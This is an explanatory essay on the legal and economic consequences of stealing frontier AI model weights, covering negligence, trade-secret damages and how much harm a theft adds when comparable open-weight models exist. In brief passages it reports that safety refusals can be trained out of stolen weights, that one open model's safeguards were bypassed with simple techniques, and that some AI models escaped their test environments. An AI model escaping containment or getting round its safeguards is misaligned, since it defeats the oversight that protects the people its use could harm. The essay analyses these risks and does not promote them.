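# Stolen AI model weights: pricing the harm and deciding who can sue

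## What a weight thief takes and who is harmed

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help, so stealing the weights amounts to stealing the model. Companies and governments worry most about the theft of frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available at the time.

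If a developer guards a frontier model badly and someone steals it, much of the harm may fall on people who have never dealt with the developer, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with the stolen model. Whether those people can make the developer pay depends mainly on tort law, the part of civil law under which injured people sue for compensation. In the United States, judges have made most of this law case by case, and each state has its own version.

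### What the copy contains

Weights are worth stealing because they condense almost everything that went into training the model. In a study of how to protect them, the research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken. A thief avoids the cost of training but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs to know the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND did not see this as much of an obstacle, since an engineer can memorize the architecture and a thief might work it out from the weights.

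The weights themselves are harder to steal. Frontier models' weights already took up terabytes when RAND wrote, which gives a developer some chance of noticing or blocking the transfer. But a developer that sells access to a model has to keep the weights on a great many machines. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, these include rented processors and machines in shared data centers, where the same weights stay unchanged through millions of requests. Because the thief only copies the weights, the developer still has its model and may not discover the theft for some time.

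Nobody can reliably recall copied model weights. Open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download, show this. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, there is no way to withdraw all the copies that people have already made. A stolen model is different at first, since one thief may hold the only outside copy and keep it secret, but once the thief shares it, the situation is much the same. A court can order someone to delete the weights, but it cannot know that no other copy exists, so the remedy it can still offer the victims is mostly money.

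The stolen copy also lacks much of the original's protection against misuse. Developers of closed models train them to refuse harmful requests, and they monitor and filter use on their own servers. The monitoring and filtering don't apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove them with some further training. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn of a thief who removes the refusals and then passes the model on.

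### Distillation, and the thefts on record

Developers complain more often about distillation than about weight theft. In distillation, a company collects another model's answers, tries to understand how that model reasons, and trains a rival model on the results. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on the practice. Townsend reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that the agencies accuse China-based AI companies of using distillation against US frontier models.

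That leaves the distiller with the cost of training an imitation that may be weaker than the original, while a weight thief has the original itself. The developer's chances of stopping the two also differ, because distillation usually means sending a model large numbers of questions, and a developer can look for such traffic and close the accounts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thought direct attacks might be simple enough to stop, but found it much harder to catch a company that buys other people's conversations with the model. Distillation also cannot reach a model that outsiders cannot question, so a foreign service that wants an unreleased model has to resort to theft.

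The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed and publicly documented theft of frontier model weights up to December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. RAND counted one earlier case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak is a confirmed theft.

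The incidents of 2026 came close to weight theft but did not involve it. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI as part of a security test and reached private code. In October, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, allegedly to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

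The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. In July 2026, KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported on a related problem, AI models that escape from their test environments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such escapes. KQED pointed out that the other developers' silence proved little, because no rule in force required them to tell the public, whereas California does require this of companies that lose personal data to hackers. A developer whose weights were stolen might well not disclose it either.

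Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities in AI security. They gave the highest score for importance to a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and stands to gain from concern about AI security. They disclose this, and RAND had the paper independently reviewed because of it.

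### Why careless storage is a negligence question

The obvious claim against a developer that failed to protect its weights is negligence. The plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less than reasonable care, that the breach in fact caused the harm, that the harm was foreseeable enough for the law to hold the developer responsible, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. A plaintiff who succeeds receives compensatory damages, money meant to put them back in the position they were in before the wrong.

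In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a company's general duty to take reasonable care not to harm the body or property of anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. They expressly include how a developer stores its models. They describe narrower duties for other kinds of harm, such as damage to reputation or emotional distress. They think much of this should also hold in other common-law countries, such as Britain and Canada, and some of it in Germany and France.

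*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that a plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness caused the damage, not just that the developer was careless and its model did the damage. Suppose a developer let far too many employees read the weights, but spies stole them through a chip flaw that no reasonable company would have found. The developer was negligent, but the theft would have happened even if it had restricted access. Courts sometimes make causation easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it raised the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the act caused the accident.

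Plaintiffs might prefer a claim in products liability, the law on defective goods, because parts of it do not require them to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan argues that it does not apply to a stolen model, because it covers harm that comes from selling or otherwise distributing a product. He imagines a developer that protects a model poorly against its own staff, one of whom steals it and uses it to kill many people. Negligence law applies to that developer, but products liability does not, because the developer has not sold or distributed the model. The argument does not depend on whether an AI model is a product. US courts have not settled that question, though a federal court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot is one.

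A court could try to stretch the rule, since some US states already apply products liability to goods that a business leases out or hands over temporarily. Ramakrishnan replies that those cases all involved businesses in a chain of distribution with a commercial motive, and that going further would bring in other rules that fit badly, such as the rule that everyone in the chain is liable for the defect. He seems right about stored weights, because theft is hard to describe as a form of distribution. A plaintiff might also avoid having to prove carelessness by relying on strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping explosives in a town, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add activities to that category.

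Negligence claims have their own weakness, because a criminal's act comes between the developer's conduct and the victim's harm. Courts sometimes make an exception to the general duty of care when someone else's crime caused the harm. According to Ramakrishnan, they often refuse to make that exception when the criminal stole something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was severe and highly foreseeable. His main example is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard it against theft and criminal use.

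It is debatable how far the comparison with anthrax holds. Anthrax has few uses outside a laboratory, whereas a frontier model is mostly used to write code and answer questions, and a developer would surely emphasize this difference. The plaintiffs would answer that developers themselves warn of serious misuse, which makes it hard to call the misuse unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect US states to reach different answers, much as they have on whether gun makers must pay for mass shootings.

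### One theft and its victims

The later questions refer to the following scenario. A US developer has trained a frontier model but not yet released it. A foreign intelligence service breaks in and copies the weights. A copy then reaches a criminal gang, which strips out the safeguards and uses the model for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Eight months after the theft, another company publishes a comparable open-weight model.

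We assume that the developer failed to take reasonable care of the weights, that investigators know who stole them, and that the thief's crime does not break the chain of responsibility between the developer's carelessness and the victims' harm. All three points are disputed.

Once the open-weight model was released, the gang could have downloaded something just as good, so some of its attacks would then have happened anyway. The added harm is the actual harm minus the baseline, which is the harm that would have occurred without the theft. It therefore depends heavily on how many attacks fall before and after the eight-month mark. Eight months is a plausible gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, and Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, gave three to six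 months as the common view. But both figures compare models already in use, and the spies took theirs before its release, so the wait for an open equivalent is longer.

The theft causes five kinds of loss, and the law does not treat them alike.

| Loss | Example from the scenario | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's loss | Rivals can run a model that only the developer was meant to have | The developer and its investors |
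| Physical injury and property damage | A patient's treatment comes too late because the hospital's computers are down | Injured people and owners of damaged property |
| Pure economic loss | A shop cannot trade because its supplier's computers are down | Businesses and individuals, often far from the attack |
| Public spending | Emergency services, repairs and investigations | Federal, US state, local and foreign governments, and so their taxpayers |
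| Lost national lead | The foreign government's developers catch up sooner | The country as a whole |

The developer is both the thief's victim and the defendant when others sue over the theft. *CloakLM* states that a competitor with the weights can offer the same model at almost no extra cost, which entirely eliminates the original provider's advantage. This description of the loss fits a commercial rival better than an intelligence service, which may never sell anything to the developer's customers.

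The general duty of care is most firmly established for injury and property damage. The shop in the table has a weaker claim. Nobody touched its computers, so it has suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the plaintiff's own body or property. Public bodies can appear in more than one row, since a city whose systems the gang locks is a direct victim and may also have to pay for helping other victims.

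The lost lead is the hardest loss to assign to anyone, because no person or company owns it. Lead time is the number of months by which one country's best models are ahead of another's. Gekker and colleagues fear that stolen weights could erase years of national advantage, though the short gap between closed and open-weight models suggests a lead of months. Part of the lead's value comes from the sales a country's developers make while they are ahead, so adding the developer's full loss to the nation's counts some of the same dollars twice.

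## The developer's own loss

The developer has its own claim against the thief, usually under trade-secret law, which protects valuable information that a company keeps confidential. The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and nearly every US state has a similar law.

A developer can lose this claim through carelessness, because under the federal act information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The test in a negligence case is slightly different, but a developer that had lost such a case over how it stored the weights would struggle to argue that its measures were reasonable. If the claim survives, the court has to decide how much the thief owes.

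### Lost profits, the thief's gain and a royalty

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained in *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd. v. the TriZetto Grp* (2023) that an owner can recover its actual loss under the act, mostly lost profits, plus whatever the thief gained, as long as nothing is counted twice. The owner can instead ask for a reasonable royalty, which is roughly the fee the thief would have paid for permission. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can add punitive damages of up to twice the compensatory damages.

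Lost profits from stolen weights may be very small. The developer can still sell access, so it loses only the customers the thief takes, and in our scenario neither the spies nor the gang competes for them. Foreign companies might later use the model to win business, but the developer would have to show which sales it lost to them. After eight months, the comparable open-weight model would have started to draw customers away even without the theft.

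The gang's gain is easier to see because it collects ransoms. Read literally, the act might let the developer claim the ransoms as profit from the use of its secret, although the money came from the hospitals and businesses that the gang attacked. It is hard to imagine a court putting the developer's claim ahead of theirs. The intelligence service may have no profits.

To set a royalty, a court imagines the license fee that the owner and the thief would have negotiated, but no US developer would license an unreleased model to a foreign spy agency. Without a real price, a jury may use development costs instead. In *Syntel*, the jury set one royalty at $142 million, exactly half of what an expert estimated the thief had saved on research. The Second Circuit sent that award back to the trial judge for review.

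### Whether the thief owes the cost of training

The largest sums come from what courts call avoided costs, the money the thief would have had to spend to get the same result without stealing. Frontier models are so expensive to train that avoided costs could be many times the developer's lost profits. US appeals courts disagree about when an owner can recover them.

*Syntel* was a dispute over Facets, a program that health insurers use to process claims. Its maker, TriZetto, had shared confidential code and tools with a subcontractor, Syntel, which went on using them to compete with TriZetto for customers. TriZetto's expert estimated TriZetto's lost profits at $8.5 million and the costs Syntel avoided at about $285 million. Syntel had made less than $1 million in profit from the work at issue. The jury awarded TriZetto the avoided costs, and the trial judge allowed an equal amount in punitive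 damages.

The Second Circuit threw out the $285 million award. TriZetto still had its software, which had gained value since the theft, and an injunction now barred Syntel from using the secrets. Its lost profits were therefore the only harm that the act compensates. The court thought a larger award would punish Syntel, and the act has a separate provision for punishment. According to Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?*, a retrial ended in a $70 million judgment for lost profits.

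A developer whose stolen weights have reached only a few people is in much the same position as TriZetto. But the injunction mattered a good deal in *Syntel*, and a court cannot expect spies or a ransomware gang to obey one. The Second Circuit also suggested that avoided costs might be available where a theft effectively destroys the secret, so that nobody can restore it to the owner or reliably estimate the owner's future profits. Posting the weights publicly online would nearly meet that description. The developer's claim could therefore grow enormously on the day of publication, even though publication would not change the costs the thief had avoided.

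IPWatchdog (2023) criticized the ruling because the act lets an owner recover its loss "and" any further gain by the thief. That is a fair reading of the text, but it would also let a developer that had lost almost nothing collect the cost of training its model a second time, which is hard to justify as compensation.

In *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (Judge Hamilton, 2024), Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, hired three Motorola engineers in Malaysia, two of whom had downloaded more than 10,000 technical documents. Hytera made a great deal of money from the theft by selling radios that worked just like Motorola's. The trial judge removed $73.6 million of avoided research costs from the jury's award because Hytera was already giving up its profits. Skipping the research had increased those profits, so taking both would have counted the same benefit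 twice.

That left $135.8 million of Hytera's profits and $271.6 million in punitive damages, and the Seventh Circuit upheld both. The award was based on Hytera's gain, which was larger than Motorola's $86.2 million in lost profits. The court upheld it even though Hytera had made many of the sales abroad. But it refused copyright damages for foreign sales, because Motorola could not prove that the engineers had copied its code from a server in Illinois. A developer with copies of its weights in several countries could also have trouble proving where they were copied, and would do better to rely on trade-secret law.

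The appeals courts disagree about damages based on avoided costs. Law360's *7th Circ. Ruling Muddies Split on Trade Secret Damages* (2024) reports that the Second Circuit knew it was departing from the Third and Seventh Circuits, and Farella lists the Seventh and Fifth as still allowing such damages. None of these courts covers California, where most of the leading US developers are headquartered.

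Consider a hypothetical case in which training cost $2 billion, and a foreign company used the stolen weights to take customers who would have brought the developer $60 million in profit. If the court follows *Syntel*, the developer recovers about $60 million, or $180 million with the highest possible punitive damages. If the court accepts avoided costs, the developer could recover $2 billion, or $6 billion with the highest possible punitive damages. The company would reply that it had saved much less than $2 billion, because it could have waited eight months and downloaded a comparable model for free.

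### What a thief can do with the weights

To claim the thief's gain, the developer has to know how much it was. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Banerjee that describes itself as hasty, goes through the ways a thief might benefit. Banerjee does not expect a thief to earn much by selling access to the model, because a country such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model was not yet on the market, the developer could also release it and undercut the thief.

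The commercial rival that *CloakLM* describes would be a more dangerous thief. A large cloud company already has the data centers and customers, so it could seriously harm the developer if its own country's courts didn't stop it.

Selling the weights themselves might be more lucrative. Banerjee thinks another country might pay $100 million or more for them, but doubts they are worth that much while open-weight models are only a few months behind. A buyer would also learn little from them about how to build the next model, since weights reveal the architecture but few of the developer's research methods.

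Banerjee sees more value in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, such as a hypothetical one that makes its owner's research five times as fast. A thief with enough computing power could use it the same way and might overtake the developer, which would be a loss to the developer's country as well as to the company. The theft in our scenario could involve such a model. Trade-secret law might count the head start as part of the thief's gain. The Second Circuit quotes a commentary that supports counting it but describes such an advantage as difficult to quantify.

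The developer would also have to prove that the thief was using its model. Banerjee suggests training the model to react to a secret passphrase, which the developer could then type in to identify a stolen copy. This works if the thief sells access to the public, but a foreign laboratory that uses the model only for its own research would never give the developer a chance to enter the passphrase. Such private research is probably both the most valuable use of stolen weights and the hardest to prove.

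### The Ding prosecution

No court appears to have put a value on stolen weights. The nearest case is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who took thousands of pages about the chips and software Google uses to train large models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The trade-secret convictions stand, and Ding is appealing.

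The loss became an issue at sentencing because federal guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger losses and can count intended as well as actual losses. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show he intended any, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They had some support from the judge, who had found that Ding never built a product with the documents. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

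On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The restitution is a poor guide to what the secrets were worth, because restitution repays a victim's proven losses and Google still had its designs. It is still the closest thing to an official valuation in the case. It is also much less than the $756,499 that another former Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had to pay for stealing a secret about self-driving cars (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*).

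The State Department took the theft more seriously, and in October it sanctioned Ding's company in Shanghai, a Beijing investment firm and three entities connected with that firm. The sanctions rest on a statute about "significant" theft of trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department's spokesperson cited billions of dollars in yearly losses, but that figure was for trade-secret theft from all US industry.

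### AMSC and Sinovel

Google could easily absorb its loss, but a smaller company may not survive such a theft. American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company, made electronics and software for wind turbines. Its largest customer was the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel. As KPBS (2018) recounts, Sinovel suddenly began refusing AMSC's shipments in 2011, and AMSC discovered that Sinovel's turbines were running a pirated version of its software. Wall Street analysts expected AMSC to fail.

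US prosecutors charged Sinovel in 2013, and a jury convicted it in January 2018. The figures below come from the U.S. Department of Justice and from the law firm Crowell & Moring's note on the sentence (2018).

| Measure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of AMSC's shares | More than $1 billion | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Loss alleged in the indictment | More than $800 million | U.S. Department of Justice |
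| Loss found by the court | More than $550 million | Crowell & Moring |
| Payment to AMSC | $57.5 million | U.S. Department of Justice |

AMSC therefore settled for about a tenth of the loss that the court found. BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case* explains that people expected difficulty collecting from the Chinese company. Motorola has had similar trouble with Hytera, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2025) held in contempt and ordered to pay $59.3 million in overdue royalties, plus interest. Sinovel and Hytera were at least companies with sales and assets. It would be harder to recover money from a foreign intelligence service, since foreign governments are generally immune from suit in US courts.

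AMSC's losses are a poor forecast of an AI developer's, because much of the damage came from a single customer's refusal to pay. Sinovel had agreed to buy more than $800 million of products and services from AMSC, and the stolen software made it easier for Sinovel to back out of the deal. Few suppliers depend so heavily on one customer who then steals from them. A frontier developer with millions of users would not lose most of its revenue in this way.

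### When shareholders can sue

The $1 billion fall in AMSC's value was a loss to its shareholders. When someone harms a company, though, the claim usually belongs to the company, so shareholders cannot sue over the fall in its value. They can sometimes bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. In Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, shareholders who accuse directors of failing to oversee security must show bad faith. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), a Delaware court dismissed such a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose customers had received malware through one of its updates, because the directors' supervision of security may have been poor but did not amount to bad faith.

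Shareholders have a better chance if the developer misled them. Under federal securities law, they must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. A developer that said little about its security may not be liable, however careless it was. Liability is more likely if the developer claimed to have strict controls that did not exist, or warned investors that a theft could happen when it already knew that one had. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), a federal appeals court let a similar claim proceed against Google's parent company, which had described security failures as only a risk although it allegedly knew of a flaw that exposed users' data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

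The damages depend on how much the false statement inflated the share price. Suppose an investor pays $100 for a share after the developer has falsely claimed that only a few vetted employees can access its model weights. The developer then admits the theft and the false claim, and the price drops to $80. An economist compares the drop with similar companies' shares and finds that $5 came from a fall across the industry. The developer will argue that part of the remaining $15 reflects the theft itself, which might have happened to an honest company too.

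Federal law also limits the award if the price rebounds. If the share trades at an average of $92 over the next 90 days, an investor who still holds it can recover at most $8. Investors who bought before the false claim usually get nothing, even though their shares fell just as far.

The loss from a fall in the share price overlaps with the developer's own loss. The price falls partly because investors expect lower profits and partly because they expect the developer to have to compensate its victims. Adding the whole fall to the lost profits and compensation payments would count the same money twice.

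### Why the public's loss is a separate question

The developer's loss is an unreliable estimate of the harm to everyone else, because it can be small when that harm is large. This makes pricing the theft harder, since a company's accounts are easier to examine than the harm to thousands of strangers. In our scenario, the gang may shut down a dozen hospitals without taking a single customer from the developer. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, points out that if the public never learns of a hack, users and national security can suffer while the company bears no direct loss.

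The developer's loss can also be much larger than the public's. A foreign cloud company might keep the stolen model's safeguards in place and sell access at half the developer's price. This could cost the developer billions of dollars, while the public would mostly see lower prices for AI.

Multiplying the developer's loss by a fixed number would not reliably measure the public's loss, which may be many times as large in one theft and almost nothing in the next. A developer that spends only enough on security to protect its own profits may therefore spend far too little to protect the hospitals.

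## How much harm the theft added when similar open models exist

How much harm the theft added depends on what criminals could already download. If no free model was nearly as capable as the stolen one, the theft may account for most of the harm the gang did with its copy.

The added harm builds up month by month:

Added harm = (H₁ − B₁) + (H₂ − B₂) + … + (H_T − B_T)

H₁ is the actual harm in the first month after the theft, B₁ is the baseline for that month, and T is the month when an equivalent model becomes free to download (month eight in our scenario). From then on, the stolen copy gives the gang no advantage, so actual harm and baseline should be equal.

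Stopping at T is a simplification. A careful estimate would also include harm after T that results from the thief's earlier advantage. For example, the gang may break into a hospital's network in month seven and lock its files in month ten, or use its early ransoms to hire more hackers.

The baseline must also exclude any open-weight model that exists only because of the theft. If a foreign laboratory had used the stolen weights to build the model it published in month eight, the developer could not cite that model to reduce its bill. The same applies if a thief publishes the stolen weights. Banerjee thinks hackers might do this for ideological reasons, but that a government would not, to avoid the diplomatic consequences.

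This approach comes from the debate over whether companies should publish model weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that critics should look at marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and older tools such as search engines. It found that most research at the time had not made this comparison. In a theft case, the marginal risk is the danger the stolen closed model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including open models.

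### How far behind open-weight models are

The latest measurement is from December 3, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date of each major open-weight release with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, when it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Other major releases started between 71 days behind (Meta's Llama 3.1) and 175 days behind (Amazon's Ergo).

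Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models have lagged the most capable models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. An earlier edition of the estimate gave three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can handle.

These estimates may understate the lag on real work. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. This is probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. A plaintiff's expert would therefore prefer private tests, and the developer's expert would prefer public ones.

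A ransomware gang cares about how well a model can hack. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), but warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The gap of six to seven months in Barry's title is measured from October, but GLM-5.3 came out in August, when it was only four or five months behind.

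Government testers got similar results for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on the separate tasks and almost seven months behind on the networks. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also put the model four months behind on hacking, but six months behind overall.

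| What the testers measured | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Best available | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
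| Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, counted back from October | Barry |

All of these lags start when a closed model goes on sale, though Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the developer in our scenario would have released its model two months after the theft, and an open equivalent took another six months, the total is the eight months we assumed. (The lag between countries, which matters for a lost national lead, is a separate measurement.)

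### How fast the baseline moves

The gang's advantage starts to shrink well before an equivalent model appears. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports how Moonshot's models scored on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3, published in the summer of 2026, solved 33.3% of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro, released in October, solved 81%. A stolen model that could solve 90% would have been far ahead of anything Moonshot offered in the summer, but only slightly ahead by November.

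Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%. But the removal does little to lower the baseline, because criminals can choose whichever free model is best at hacking, and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% on the same test.

Models with similar average scores can differ greatly in what they can do. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of building exploits, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious result, running an attacker's own code through a flaw in the engine that Chrome uses for web pages, on any of the 41 tasks. The best models in the comparison achieved it on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the results are a fairly good guide to what a stolen copy could do. If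 the gang had used this kind of exploit at the time, the developer could hardly have argued that Kimi K3 would have done just as well.

That argument became much easier to make within weeks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws behind the fixes and built attacks that could steal the passwords of anyone who merely opened a web page. Z.ai's safeguards do not help much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

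Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has a commercial interest in warning about open ones. But if someone stole Anthropic's weights, its lawyers could use the same findings to argue for a high baseline.

An early theft also gives defenders less time to fix flaws. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before criminals had anything similar. If spies steal such a model before its release and criminals get hold of it, the criminals can attack those flaws before the defenders fix them. Some of the attacks in the first months would therefore not have happened without the theft, because the defenders would have fixed the flaws before an open model could find them.

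### What evidence could fix the baseline

Researchers could run an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model improves people's performance at a task. In 2024, OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students questions about making biological threats. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The participants with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. For a theft case, the control group should instead have the best open-weight model available when the gang attacked. The trial could take place years later, since the open models of the time would still be available and the court could order the developer to supply the stolen one.

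Comparing the models on the same tests would be cheaper, but test results do not translate directly into numbers of victims. Attacking AISI's main simulated network takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, but nobody defends the network and the attacker faces no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that does twice as well there may not let a gang attack twice as many hospitals, especially if the gang spends most of its time negotiating ransoms.

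Attack statistics measure real harm but are easy to misread. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a surge in disclosures of critical software flaws in October 2026. If a theft had happened just before it, a simple comparison of attacks before and after the theft would have included some of the surge's effects in the harm attributed to the theft.

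A better method is to compare the gang with gangs that did not have the stolen model. Suppose the gang carried out 200 attacks in the eight months before it got the weights and 400 in the eight months after, while attacks by other gangs rose by 25%. Without the theft, the gang would probably have carried out 250 attacks in the second period, so the theft added 150 attacks rather than 200.

The method has its own weaknesses. The baseline of 250 is too high if the gang shared its copy, because the theft then contributed to the other gangs' attacks. It is too low if the gang took victims whom other gangs would otherwise have attacked. Victims also hide attacks, and probably not at a constant rate.

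If a trial happens before an equivalent open model exists, the court also has to predict when one will appear. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes open models' lag as roughly constant so far, but suggests that its future depends on which companies keep publishing their weights. Meta and Alibaba have both wavered on doing so. The developer's liability could therefore depend partly on a competitor's business strategy.

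### Why a large total may leave victims with nothing

In the example, the gang carries out 400 attacks instead of the expected 250, and each attack costs its victim $5 million. The theft therefore added 150 attacks and $750 million in harm.

None of the victims may be able to collect any of it. In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. The attributable fraction is the share of the attacks that the theft added:

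(400 − 250) / 400 = 37.5%

If nothing distinguishes the 400 victims from one another, each has a 37.5% chance of being one of the 150 attacked because of the theft rather than one of the 250 whom the gang would have attacked anyway. All 400 therefore lose their lawsuits, although everyone agrees that the theft cost the group $750 million.

Now suppose there are 600 attacks. The theft added 350 of them, so the added harm is $1.75 billion and the attributable fraction is 58%. Every victim meets the test, so the developer could have to pay all 600 a total of $3 billion, which is $1.25 billion more than the harm the theft added.

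| Attacks | Added harm | Attributable fraction | What the victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $750 million | 37.5% | Nothing |
| 500 | $1.25 billion | 50% | Nothing |
| 501 | $1.255 billion | 50.1% | $2.505 billion |
| 600 | $1.75 billion | 58.3% | $3 billion |

The result reverses when the number of attacks exceeds twice the baseline. Courts have faced this problem in cases about drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a federal appeals court held that families who relied on statistics had to show that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

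Because recovery depends on whether the theft doubled the number of attacks, a small error in the baseline can decide the case. If the experts can agree only that the baseline was between 180 and 320 attacks, the added harm for 400 attacks is between $400 million and $1.1 billion. The attributable fraction is between 20% and 55%, a range that includes the 50% that corresponds to a doubling, so the victims might recover nothing or $2 billion.

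Victims have a better chance if they can show that they belong to a smaller group in which the theft caused a higher fraction of the attacks. Suppose half of the 400 attacks came in the first four months, when open models were weaker and the gang would have managed only 90 without the stolen model. The fraction for these 200 victims is 55%, so they can recover in full. The fraction for the 200 later victims is only 20%. The victims' lawyers could also group them by type of attack, and the most useful group would be those hit with exploits that no open model could yet build. The developer's lawyers would propose different groups.

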